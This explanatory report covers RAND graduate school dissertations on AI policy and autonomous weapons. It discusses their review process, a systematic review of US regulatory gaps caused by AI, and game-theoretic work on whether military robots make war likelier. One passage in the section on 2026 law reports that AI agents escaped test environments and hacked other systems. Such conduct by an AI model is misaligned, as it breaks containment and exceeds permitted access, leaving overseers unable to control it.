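# RAND graduate school dissertations on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and emerging technology

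## How RAND dissertations are written, approved and published

RAND is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, often for the US government and armed forces. It runs its own graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy, whose doctoral students work on RAND research projects while they study for a Ph.D. in policy analysis. RAND publishes their dissertations on its website in a series numbered RGSD, alongside its staff reports. Some of the dissertations concern new technology: artificial intelligence (AI), drones, computer security, and autonomous weapon systems, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The dissertations are checked differently from RAND reports, which affects how much readers can rely on their conclusions, but readers can easily confuse the two because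 both carry RAND's name.

### The school and its names

RAND founded the school in 1970 as one of the first eight graduate programs in public policy in the United States and the only one inside a think tank. According to RAND (2005), it was called the RAND Graduate Institute until 1987, then the RAND Graduate School, and from 2004 the Frederick S. Pardee RAND Graduate School. Pardee, who was an economic analyst at RAND from 1957 to 1971 and then did well in real estate, gave the school $10 million. The 2004 date differs slightly from that in RAND (2003), which announced the gift and the new name together on December 4, 2003.

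The school's present name is recent. A funder still used the Pardee name for a gift of May 2025, and RAND was using the new name by June 2026. The degree is still called the Frederick S. Pardee Ph.D. in Policy Analysis. Dissertations cited as "PRGS", "Pardee RAND" or "RAND School" all come from the same institution.

The school has grown but remains small. RAND counted 88 students at the end of 2003 and 107 in October 2005. The regional accreditor's record, WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy*, now lists the equivalent of 203 full-time graduate students, a second campus in Arlington, Virginia, and new master's degrees in national security policy (2024) and technology policy (2025). The teachers are mostly RAND's own researchers. In an interview with RAND (2026), the dean, Nancy Staudt, says they spend the day on policy research and then teach it in the classroom. RAND researchers also employ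 the students and usually sit on the committees that judge their dissertations.

### From question to approval

A dissertation question often begins in project work. In the school's project placements, students work with RAND mentors on problems that decisionmakers have brought. RAND describes these placements as "providing a foundation for their Ph.D. dissertation." Students have some freedom because they choose which projects to join. In 2019, applicants also chose one of three streams, one of which dealt with technology and its consequences for society. These arrangements don't oblige students to write about what a RAND client wants to know, but they make such topics convenient because the data, the contacts and the likely supervisors are already at RAND.

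The projects also pay the students' living costs. In 2003 and 2005 RAND advertised fellowships that covered all tuition and health care, with a stipend that depended on project work. Pardee RAND Graduate School's *Apply to Pardee RAND* shows that by October 2019 the school covered full tuition only in the first year, gave a partial scholarship in the second and charged reduced tuition after that. Students also earned a research fellowship by working on RAND projects.

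Whether this counts as a job became a legal question when students sought to join the United Auto Workers union. RAND objected, but in August 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, ruled that the students are employees because RAND compensates them for work on its research projects, regardless of any academic credit they also receive (NLRB, 2024). According to *NLRB Reaffirms that Graduate Students Are Statutory Employees under NLRA*, by the employment lawyers Thelen, Stanevich and Harriger, RAND's student handbook calls the fellowship "not a grant" and requires students to work. They log their hours under project codes, much as the research staff do. Students who work fewer hours than required owe RAND money, and those who work more keep the extra pay.

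The 2019 terms also included internal dissertation funding, for which students competed. Some students find outside sponsors. The Haynes Foundation's *Grant Detail* (2016), for example, lists a $20,000 dissertation fellowship for Marlon Graf, a student at the school, to study sources of innovation in the Los Angeles economy.

Larger gifts reach the school as a whole. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker long interested in AI policy, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 and $2.5 million in May 2025, to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) both list the school among four initiatives to which Matheny allocated the money. The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking recommended both gifts. Good Ventures doesn't connect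 the money to any particular dissertation on AI, so it would be a stretch to conclude that Open Philanthropy paid for one. A dissertation's acknowledgments are the place to check who funded it. RAND's *Research Integrity* commits the organization to disclosing who funded its published research.

A faculty committee supervises each student's dissertation, reviews the text and approves it, which allows the dissertation to count toward the doctorate. The members are usually RAND researchers, sometimes with one from outside, and RAND publishes their names. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation on whether autonomous weapons make armed conflict more likely, had a committee of Angela O'Mahony (chair), Todd C. Helmus and Justin Grana. Hale's *Expanding the Use of Time/Frequency Difference of Arrival Geolocation* (2012), on how military drones could locate radio transmitters, had a committee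 of Brien Alkire (chair), Carl Rhodes and Sherrill Lingel.

### Committee approval and peer review

RAND attaches a standard statement to each publication, and the wording depends on the series. The statement on a dissertation says that the student's committee supervised, reviewed and approved the work, but it does not promise peer review, as the one for research reports does. For example, the page for *How Do We Know What Information Sharing Is Really Worth?* (Jackson, 2014), a report on evaluating how intelligence and police agencies share information, states that "All RAND research reports undergo rigorous peer review".

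Committee approval guarantees that named researchers followed the project, could object to its design while the student could still change it, and found the result good enough for a Ph.D. They may have had closer contact with the work than a reviewer who first sees it as a finished draft. But the people who advised the student on the method also decide whether it was sound. If the committee and the student miss the same problem, the procedure, as RAND describes it, includes no new reader who might notice it.

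RAND also organizes its own peer review as a further check. The criteria are in RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), which dates from 1997 and has been revised several times. It groups the standards under six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. It also gives guidance for a project's kickoff, the work itself and the review of the finished product. The transparency section asks research teams to report their assumptions, data, methods and limitations as fully as is feasible. Reviewers do not normally rerun the analysis or collect the data again, and a report can meet all the standards and still reach a wrong conclusion or make an inaccurate forecast.

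RAND also says that its "research products" go through an exacting quality-assurance process, which could be read as covering everything on its website, so there is some doubt about whether dissertations are included. The statements attached to each series are a better guide because they are more specific. A dissertation may well have had critical readers beyond its committee, at a seminar or among the author's project colleagues, but RAND does not promise that it did.

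Some of the same people work on dissertations and RAND reports, even where the procedures differ. Alkire, who chaired Hale's committee, is a senior operations researcher who has more than sixty peer-reviewed RAND reports and has served on eight dissertation committees, according to his RAND staff profile, *Brien Alkire*. A chair with that experience knows what RAND's reviewers would ask and can ask it early. A strong committee is therefore a reason to expect a good dissertation, but it doesn't make the dissertation peer-reviewed.

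### Publication and its delays

After approval, the dissertation enters the RGSD series. Hale's is numbered RGSD308, and more recent dissertations have longer numbers that begin with RGSDA, such as RGSDA319-1. Research reports have the prefix RR instead (Jackson's is RR380), so a reader can tell from the number alone which of the two procedures applies. In 2012 RAND said the series "reproduces" dissertations the committee has approved, which suggests that the content was not reviewed again before publication.

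The standard statements need some care as historical evidence, because RAND evidently updates their wording across the whole series. RAND's current page for Hale's dissertation describes it as part of a series by candidates at the RAND School of Public Policy, a name the school did not have in 2012. In this case the substance is the same, since the 2012 front matter already described supervision, review and approval by the faculty committee.

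RAND can take months or years to publish a dissertation after it is submitted. Hale submitted in September 2012, and RAND published the dissertation about two months later, on November 12. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* was submitted in August 2023 and published almost three years later, on July 9, 2026. RAND gives no reason for the gap on the publication page, and two cases are too few to establish what is typical.

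Citing the work by its year of publication makes it look like research from 2026, but its evidence and its picture of the technology can be no newer than the summer of 2023. That is a long gap for work on military AI. The delay also distorts judgments of its influence. Other researchers could not cite the RAND edition before July 2026, so a low citation count at the end of that year is almost no guide to the work's quality. The submission date is more useful both for dating the research and for judging its influence.

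### Tracing later use

Authors or RAND republish material from some dissertations as journal articles, book chapters or reports. Matching passages, tables or data establish republication, as does a note in the later work acknowledging the dissertation. Another piece by the same author on the same subject is not enough. If the material reappears in a peer-reviewed journal, reviewers have examined at least that portion, which partly makes up for what committee approval lacks.

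Citations are easier to find but harder to interpret, because a reference list shows only that a later author knew of the dissertation. A reader has to check the passage around the reference to see whether that author used a number, definition or argument from the dissertation or only listed it as background reading. A citation by the dissertation's own author or a committee member is weak evidence that the work reached a wider audience.

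The loosest form of later use is when a dissertation's author or a committee member goes on working in the field. The evidence for this is dated publication lists, which can mislead. Alkire and Lingel, who both served on Hale's committee, went on to write several RAND reports together, including two in 2018 on military command and control. In 2025 Alkire co-wrote a RAND survey of advances in AI algorithms. These publications show that the two worked together and that Alkire's career moved toward AI. Crediting Hale's dissertation with any of this would require more direct evidence, such as a later report that reuses Hale's model for estimating how accurately aircraft can locate a transmitter.

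RAND's reports can also influence its dissertations. Alkire was the lead author of *Applications for Navy Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2010 RAND study. Two years later, Hale submitted a dissertation on military drones to a committee chaired by Alkire. The dates make it plausible that the study shaped Hale's question, or at least that it explains why Alkire was a natural choice as chair. Proof would have to come from the dissertation itself, such as a citation, a borrowed scenario or an acknowledgement. When a dissertation agrees with a RAND report that a committee member helped write, the two findings are not independent, and their agreement should count for less.

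### The selection

This report discusses a selection of the school's dissertations. The school had awarded 181 doctorates by October 2005 and has awarded more since, so a handful of titles on technology cannot support claims about the whole series, its average quality or its usual influence. Besides the two in the table, the selection includes a systematic review (a literature review that follows a written protocol) of regulatory gaps, cases in which existing United States law does not deal adequately with what AI makes possible. It also includes work on AI in research funding and on computer security.

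| Dissertation | Submitted | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberly N. Hale, *Expanding the Use of Time/Frequency Difference of Arrival Geolocation* | September 2012 | Should the US military equip its drones to locate radio transmitters by comparing the arrival time and frequency of a signal at several aircraft? | A computer model that estimates the accuracy of the technique, a comparison with direction finding, and estimates of equipment and staffing needs |
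| *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* | August 2023 | Do autonomous weapon systems make states readier to use force? | A game-theoretic model (a mathematical account of a conflict in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other) and a survey on Russian public support for intervention |

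## A systematic review of where AI outruns United States law

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria's dissertation, *The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society* (January 2020, RGSDA319-1), is the systematic review in this selection. He looked for places where AI had outgrown American law or soon would, found 50 regulatory gaps, and concluded that governments could deal with most of them by adapting existing rules. The count is fairly reliable, but the conclusion is weaker because a count of problems doesn't show how serious they are and the literature he read ends in early 2018.

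### How he found the gaps

Gutierrez Gaviria's protocol fixed where he would search and what would count as relevant, which made it harder to pick only the sources that suited an argument. He searched four academic databases covering the hard and social sciences and got 5,240 candidate articles. After screening, he kept 241, or just under 5 percent, dating from 1976 to February 2018.

He asked which regulatory gaps AI causes in the United States and what patterns they share. He separated AI's methods, such as machine learning, from its applications, such as self-driving cars. He found that applications caused more of the gaps than methods did, and that most gaps were in federal or state law.

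Gutierrez Gaviria sorted the gaps by subject, using a scheme he adapted from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo had divided AI policy into justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labor. Gutierrez Gaviria used eight themes, including accountability, the classification of individuals, the justice system and the use of force.

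The protocol makes his review easier to check than an ordinary literature survey, since another researcher could run the same searches and compare the results. But he could only find problems that academics had already written about. His list also mixes gaps that existed when he wrote with gaps that scholars expected, so a predicted gap that never appeared still counts among the 50.

### Four ways for a law to fail

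Gutierrez Gaviria also sorted the gaps by what had gone wrong with the law, using a framework he adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar who studies how law responds to new technology.

| Type of gap | What is wrong | Share | Gaps out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The technology is hard to classify, so it is unclear how existing rules apply | 42% | 21 |
| Targeting | A rule covers cases it shouldn't, or misses cases it should cover | 26% | 13 |
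| Obsolescence | The technology makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | 20% | 10 |
| Novelty | The technology makes possible something that needs its own response from government | 12% | 6 |

He gave these percentages in *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, a Brookings summary of the study for general readers. Each converts to a whole number of gaps, and together they account for all 50.

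Gutierrez Gaviria's example of novelty is medical software that keeps learning. He writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on randomized controlled trials to certify high-risk medical devices. These trials work best on products that stay the same, but an algorithm that reads x-rays and revises its findings every day from new patient data may have changed a good deal by the time the trial ends. He concludes that the FDA would probably have to adapt its standard.

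His example of obsolescence is car insurance. In 1988 California required insurers to give safe drivers a 20 percent discount, which rewarded people for driving carefully. The owner of a self-driving car could have a clean record without ever driving. The discount would then cost insurers money without improving anyone's driving.

A poorly targeted rule can cover too much or too little. His example of one that covers too much is Colorado's law on drunk driving. Suppose a drunk person takes a fully autonomous car home, and the car malfunctions and kills someone. Colorado law appeared not to distinguish between a human driver and an autonomous system, so the passenger might be liable as an impaired driver, even though a drunk-driving law should encourage drunk people to take such a car.

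Uncertainty, the largest group, includes the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense published a definition in 2012. Some scholars argued that weapons already in the American arsenal met it, while the government held that no such weapons existed yet.

Another reader might sort some of these examples differently. The FDA already had a standard for medical devices, but it no longer worked, which sounds like obsolescence. The Colorado case could be one of uncertainty, since it depends on whether someone who isn't controlling a car is its driver.

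Gutierrez Gaviria did the coding alone, so we don't know how often a second coder would have disagreed. The usual check is to have two people code the same material separately and compare their answers. If both assigned types at random in the proportions he found, they would agree about 30 percent of the time, so agreement would have to be well above that to suggest the coding was reliable.

Still, coding errors are unlikely to overturn his main result, because novel gaps would be a majority only if he had misclassified 20 of the other 44. The ranking of the other types is less secure. If five of the 21 gaps under uncertainty belonged under targeting, targeting would become the largest group.

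### A gap in algorithmic decision-making

Two of the eight themes, the justice system and the classification of individuals, concern software that helps officials or companies make decisions about people. A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), shows how such a gap in the law arises and what closing one means.

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The court's background report on him included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. On appeal, Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, because the company kept its formula secret and he couldn't check the scores.

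That right is much older than the software. It was unclear whether the right gave a defendant access to the formula or only to the facts that went into it. This is a gap of uncertainty under Gutierrez Gaviria's definitions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court closed the gap without a new statute. It ruled that judges could consider the scores but not use them to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The court also required the scores to come with written warnings about the program's limits.

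This looks like a good example of what Gutierrez Gaviria expected, because an old rule stretched to cover a new technology. But Loomis never saw the formula, and we can't tell from the ruling whether a written warning changes how much weight a judge gives to a risk score. A court can settle what the law requires without resolving the original complaint. So even if adaptation closes most of the 50 gaps, it may not solve the problems that made people notice them.

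### Self-driving cars and facial recognition

Gutierrez Gaviria also wrote two case studies. One is on how self-driving cars could indirectly affect urban sprawl. A commuter who can work or sleep in the car gives up less by living far from the office, so people might move farther out and cities might spread. The cars could also free land that cities now use for parking, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

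The rules relevant to sprawl are zoning codes, fuel taxes and road tolls, which different levels of government control. Traffic law has little to do with sprawl because it isn't a road safety problem. A legislator who looked only at laws that mention cars or software would probably miss the relevant rules.

RAND researchers had already studied self-driving cars at length. Nidhi Kalra, who served on the dissertation's faculty committee, co-wrote *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2016), a RAND guide for policymakers. The guide lists changes in travel demand among the technology's possible disadvantages and discusses the liability of drivers, insurers and manufacturers.

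Gutierrez Gaviria cites the guide in his chapter on accountability, which is direct evidence that he used it to consider who is responsible for a self-driving car. The citation is only indirect evidence that the guide influenced his case study on sprawl, although the guide's coverage of travel demand makes this plausible. Because Kalra was on his committee, any agreement with Anderson and colleagues adds little independent support.

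The other case study is facial recognition. Police could already compare a face with a photograph, but software lets them do so for everyone who walks past a camera. American governments have used both old and new rules for the technology. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before facial recognition was common in consumer products. Facebook users later sued under the act over a feature that recognized faces in photographs, and the company agreed to pay $650 million. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The Illinois case supports Gutierrez Gaviria's view, but the old law worked because legislators had written it with biometric technology in mind.

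### Does the count support the conclusion?

In the Brookings article, Gutierrez Gaviria calls existing American policy "relatively well-suited" to the social challenges of AI. He found few cases, if any, that would require an overhaul of government. His main evidence is that only six of the 50 gaps are novel.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Gaps of uncertainty, targeting and obsolescence are defined as defects in existing rules, so the 44 of 50 gaps sorted into those types must involve existing rules. Adapting the old rule isn't necessarily the best remedy, since a legislature might reasonably repeal an obsolete rule and write a new one.

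He also argues that adapting existing law can resolve even the novel gaps. This makes his conclusion more consistent but harder to test, because almost any new law amends or borrows from an older one.

The FDA example shows the difficulty. In December 2022 Congress changed the law on medical devices to let manufacturers get FDA approval for a plan of future changes to a product, then make those changes without a new application each time. Gutierrez Gaviria could fairly call this an adaptation, since the FDA kept its role and most of its procedures. But it took an act of Congress, so someone who thinks AI needs new legislation could also cite it as support.

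The count also gives every gap equal weight. California's insurance discount and the definition of an autonomous weapon each make up 2 percent of the total, although one affects the price of car insurance and the other affects who might be killed in war. If a novel gap mattered on average eight times as much as any other, the six novel gaps would together outweigh the remaining 44. Nobody has established such a ratio, but without some measure of severity, a count can't support a judgment about whether the law as a whole is adequate.

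The review's most serious problem is the age of its sources. The newest article Gutierrez Gaviria reviewed appeared four months before OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. The sources could include a good deal about self-driving cars and medical software, but very little about general-purpose AI, which refers to models usable for a wide range of tasks.

Later scholars have put more emphasis on the technology itself. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) observe that governments are increasingly considering how to regulate AI as a technology, as well as its particular applications, but that legal scholars had so far contributed little to that discussion. If they are right, a review of the earlier literature would find mostly problems with applications, even if the technology as a whole also needed regulation.

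Gutierrez Gaviria later co-authored *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a systematic review that narrowed 1,781 documents to 86 papers. It identified 13 categories of large-scale risk, from environmental harm and structural discrimination to failures of governance and loss of control over AI. The review classifies risks rather than defects in American law, so the two lists can't be compared directly. But loss of control is hard to address by adjusting a rule, and it might require a legal overhaul.

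*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed a long list of worries about AI, including fraud, cyberattacks and copyright. It concluded that some needed an immediate regulatory response but many did not. A view close to Gutierrez Gaviria's therefore still had support after chatbots arrived. That doesn't answer the objection about weight, because a few serious concerns could still justify major legislation.

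Gutierrez Gaviria wrote that updating existing rules would probably be enough "for now", and that future applications and methods of AI might change that. With that qualification, his conclusion is a reasonable reading of what scholars had written by early 2018, but it is a much less useful guide for legislators in 2026.

### The law in 2026

Some governments have since decided that adapting old rules is not enough. The European Union passed a separate AI Act in 2024, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). These powers apply to the model itself, regardless of how people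 use it.

A California law passed in September 2025 is a closer test of the claim than European legislation, which can't refute a claim about American law. The California law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These are new duties for a new kind of company, and they are difficult to describe as an update of something older.

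Plaintiffs are also still using older laws against AI companies. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's existing laws against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

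The suit itself involves a gap of uncertainty, which will stay open until a court rules on whether a law on unfair business practices can stop research on AI. The plaintiffs found an existing law to use against a risk that its drafters had probably never considered, which seems to support Gutierrez Gaviria, but filing a suit shows only that lawyers think the argument is worth making. If the plaintiffs lose because the law doesn't cover AI research, the case will become evidence for new legislation.

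New laws have gaps as well. By October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. This might be what Gutierrez Gaviria calls a targeting gap, in which a rule misses cases it should cover. His four types remain useful here, even though he designed his review for American law and drew his examples from a time when the technology was much weaker.

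### Later use of the review

Gutierrez Gaviria published a version of the dissertation in a law journal, with the same research questions and the same figures for the search and screening. Republication made the work easier for legal scholars to find, but it may not have added much checking, because students edit most American law journals and many articles appear without outside peer review.

The Brookings article presented the findings to policymakers. By then he was a fellow in AI governance at Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law. He kept the percentages and one example of each type but left out the details of the search, including the February 2018 cutoff, so people who read only the article could not tell how old the evidence was.

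Gutierrez Gaviria again used a systematic review to study AI policy in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, working with colleagues and on newer literature. All of these uses involve him, so they are weak evidence that his 50 gaps influenced other researchers.

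## Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

One of Gutierrez Gaviria's 50 regulatory gaps is the lack of a settled definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, governments can't agree on what to restrict, and researchers who study whether such weapons cause wars may have different machines in mind. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of winning, lowering the economic costs of fighting or increasing the political benefits. The first two effects are plausible, though much depends on who has the weapons. The author's survey gives little support to the third.

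### Two definitions of the same weapon

The Patriot air defense system, which the US Army has used since the 1980s, has an automatic mode in which it picks out incoming missiles and fires at them unless an operator intervenes. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode counts as autonomous. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which a Patriot can't do, so under that definition it was automated.

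Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, classified them by the human's role. A person selects the targets for a human-in-the-loop weapon. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects its own targets, but a supervisor can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon is fully autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) points out that the American definition of autonomous weapons covers the last two categories.

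A supervisor's power to override a weapon may be of little use when there are only seconds to act. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew, even though soldiers were supervising the system.

Governments and campaigners also disagree about how much human control is enough. In 2013 the British advocacy group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The standard in Pentagon policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a commander sends out a swarm of drones to destroy any tank they find in a ten-kilometer square over the next six hours, the commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, which might satisfy the Pentagon's standard. But nobody has decided to attack any particular tank, so the swarm would probably fail a strict version of Article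 36's standard.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional arms. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) writes that the lack of an agreed definition has hampered the talks. The parties did agree in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons. This principle was easier to accept because it didn't specify what a responsible human has to do.

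Some American military writers now focus on how to use autonomous weapons responsibly. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, proposes principles for using them, and *Navigating the Minefield* (2025) recommends adapting the existing rules of engagement and investing in AI that can explain its output. Adapting the rules of engagement is the kind of remedy Gutierrez Gaviria expected to work. The new rules could make one country's forces more careful, but they don't bind an adversary, and a government can rewrite its own rules during a war.

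*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses another definition, "military robots controlled by AI algorithms", which depends on how the machine works and doesn't specify who selects the target. An AI-driven supply truck might count, while a Patriot running on conventional software might not. The broad definition does little to weaken the argument, because a robot can make war easier for its owner to wage whether or not it chooses its own targets. But the conclusions are about military robots in general, so a ban on weapons that select their own targets might leave much of the problem in place.

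### The model and its three routes to war

The author is almost certainly Krystyna Marcinek. According to her staff biography at the Center for Global Security Research, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, she was a Ph.D. fellow at the RAND school and was building a game-theoretic model of how unmanned weapons, including autonomous ones, affect the likelihood that states will use force against each other. She had previously worked for the Polish government and military, mainly on Russian influence in the region.

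Marcinek developed a framework for decisions about using force when a new technology is available, then applied it in a model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, a competitor of the United States, such as Russia, decides whether to use force against that country based on what it expects to gain and lose and whether it believes the United States would defend the country.

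A toy calculation, which is not the dissertation's model, shows how the three routes work. Suppose a state attacks if pV + B − c is above zero, where p is the probability of winning, V is the value of winning (set here at 100), B is the political benefit of fighting and c is the cost.

| Situation | p | B | c | pV + B − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without robots | 0.4 | 0 | 45 | −5 |
| Better prospects of success | 0.5 | 0 | 45 | +5 |
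| Lower economic costs | 0.4 | 0 | 35 | +5 |
| Greater political benefits | 0.4 | 10 | 45 | +5 |

Each change is enough to turn peace into war, but only because the state was already close to attacking. If the war cost 80 instead of 45, the starting result would be −40, and all three changes together would raise it only to −10, so the state would stay at peace. Robots would therefore matter most in disputes that were already dangerous. This fits Marcinek's conclusion that none of the effects is guaranteed and that each would give competitors a marginal incentive to use force.

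The toy calculation also leaves out the other side's weapons. Two opponents can't both become more likely to win the same war, so if they acquire equally good robots, the changes in their prospects may cancel out. The first route is therefore most dangerous when one side gets ahead, or when each side believes it is ahead. Lower costs don't cancel out, because the costs of war can fall for both sides at once.

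Lowering the costs of war doesn't necessarily make war more likely. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because fighting is costly, there is normally some settlement that both sides should prefer to it. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100. The challenger thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning a war, while the defender puts the challenger's chance at 50 percent. If war costs each of them 20, the challenger will accept any settlement worth at least 45 and the defender will concede up to 70, so they can settle. If war costs each of them only 5, the challenger wants at least 60 and the defender will concede no more than 55, so the same disagreement about who would win leads to war. On this account, high costs help prevent war partly because they allow a settlement even when states misjudge their chances of winning.

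In a separate RAND research report, *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, Marcinek and Han (2023) found that Russia wanted cheap drones and robots that would make its operations more effective and reduce its losses. It sought to replace soldiers with machines rather than just support them. These aims closely match the first two routes, and fewer dead soldiers could also make a war easier to defend politically.

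But Marcinek and Han also found Russia well behind the United States, Israel and China. Its first armed drone had entered service only in late 2020, and they expected sanctions to hold back its AI and robotics. Russia has since expanded its production, and by 2025 it was launching thousands of long-range attack drones a month at Ukraine. Most flew to targets that people had chosen in advance, so they are better evidence about cheap unmanned weapons than about autonomous ones. The war has also remained enormously expensive and deadly. Cheap weapons lower the cost of each strike, but total spending can still rise if both sides buy far more of them.

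### Why Marcinek doesn't recommend cheaper fighting

Marcinek advises the United States to use technology to improve its chances of success and lower its mobilization costs (the costs of getting forces ready and into position), rather than concentrate on making the fighting itself cheaper. The aim is to deter a competitor from attacking a third country by making the American commitment to that country more credible.

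This is puzzling at first, because if fighting cost less, the United States would presumably be more willing to fight, which should also make its commitment more credible. The explanation may lie in when the United States incurs each cost.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the United States values the third country's independence at 60 and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the competitor will attack if American forces stay at home. If the forces deploy, the competitor believes they would fight and doesn't attack. Deployment therefore avoids an expected loss of 12 (20 percent of 60). If mobilization costs 15, the United States will stay at home. If mobilization costs 10, the United States will deploy and prevent the war. Lowering the cost of fighting wouldn't change that decision, because no fighting occurs when deterrence succeeds. The cost of fighting matters here only if it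 is so high that the competitor doubts the United States would fight.

Better prospects of success help because they reduce the attacker's chance of winning and give the United States more reason to defend the country. In the table, moving p from 0.5 back to 0.4 returns the attacker to −5. Making war cheaper for the United States would not change the attacker's chances in battle, although it might make American intervention more likely. It could also backfire if competitors copied the technology, making war cheaper for them too.

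The argument assumes that the United States can mobilize before an attack. If it could mobilize only afterward, a dollar saved on mobilization would have the same effect on its decision as a dollar saved on fighting. The advice therefore makes the most sense in a slow crisis, when there is time to move forces before fighting starts.

Cheap mobilization can also make threats less credible. An expensive deployment is persuasive partly because a bluffing government would be unlikely to pay for it, so a competitor learns less from a deployment that costs almost nothing. Fast mobilization can frighten the other side into moving first, as many historians think it did in July 1914. Cheap mobilization could help prevent a war if it puts a capable force in place, but probably not if it only makes threats cheaper.

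*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report that drew on a wargame, warned that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones might not look like a strong security commitment. American troops in a threatened country help deter an attack partly because an attacker would have to risk killing them, which would put pressure on Washington to respond. Robots don't create that pressure, which is a further reason to doubt that cheaper, less risky fighting would deter an attack.

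Automation could also make an aggressor's threats more credible. An article on automated nuclear weapons in the online security policy publication War on the Rocks describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite Russia's destruction. It might be more believable if a computer controlled the response and nobody could call it off. Marcinek's advice is about conventional war, but an aggressor with this option might keep the United States out despite its better weapons and quicker mobilization.

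### The survey of Russian opinion

Marcinek also surveyed Russians about a proposed military intervention. She found that robotic technology had no significant effect on their support, and that moral arguments could influence it the most.

This result bears most directly on the third route, in which a government might gain politically from using robots if the public were more willing to support a war where machines replaced soldiers. Marcinek found no sign of greater support in the case she tested, so her survey gives no reason to raise B above zero on account of public opinion. It has no bearing on the first two routes, which depend on whether robots would win battles or save money.

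A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small effect. A survey with two groups of 500 people, about half of whom support an intervention, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points between the groups, but it would often miss a smaller one. Detecting a difference of four or five points with the same reliability takes about 2,000 people in each group. A small change in opinion could still matter to a government that was close to going to war.

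Surveys in Russia are also difficult because people have a reason to hide their opposition. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia introduced penalties for discrediting its armed forces. This distorts a comparison between randomly chosen groups less than it distorts an ordinary poll, because people in every group have the same reason to be careful. But if nearly everyone feels obliged to express support, using robots can't raise expressed support much.

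Surveys about a proposed intervention could also miss an effect that appears later, because respondents haven't yet seen any casualties. During the first Chechen war, in the 1990s, soldiers' mothers became some of the most prominent critics of the Russian government. If robots reduce casualties, the political benefit may come months into a war, when opposition would otherwise have grown.

Leaders can also benefit in other ways, such as through prestige or support from officers and arms manufacturers. The third route therefore remains possible, but evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than Russian public opinion. The null result is also weak evidence about democracies, where leaders face voters and casualties may do them more political damage.

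The finding about moral arguments suggests that a government would gain more support for a war by arguing that it is just than by talking about its autonomous weapons. Vladimir Putin made a moral argument in February 2022, when he justified invading Ukraine with false claims of genocide in the east of the country. Moral arguments can also turn people against a war, so the finding doesn't imply that the public is easy to persuade.

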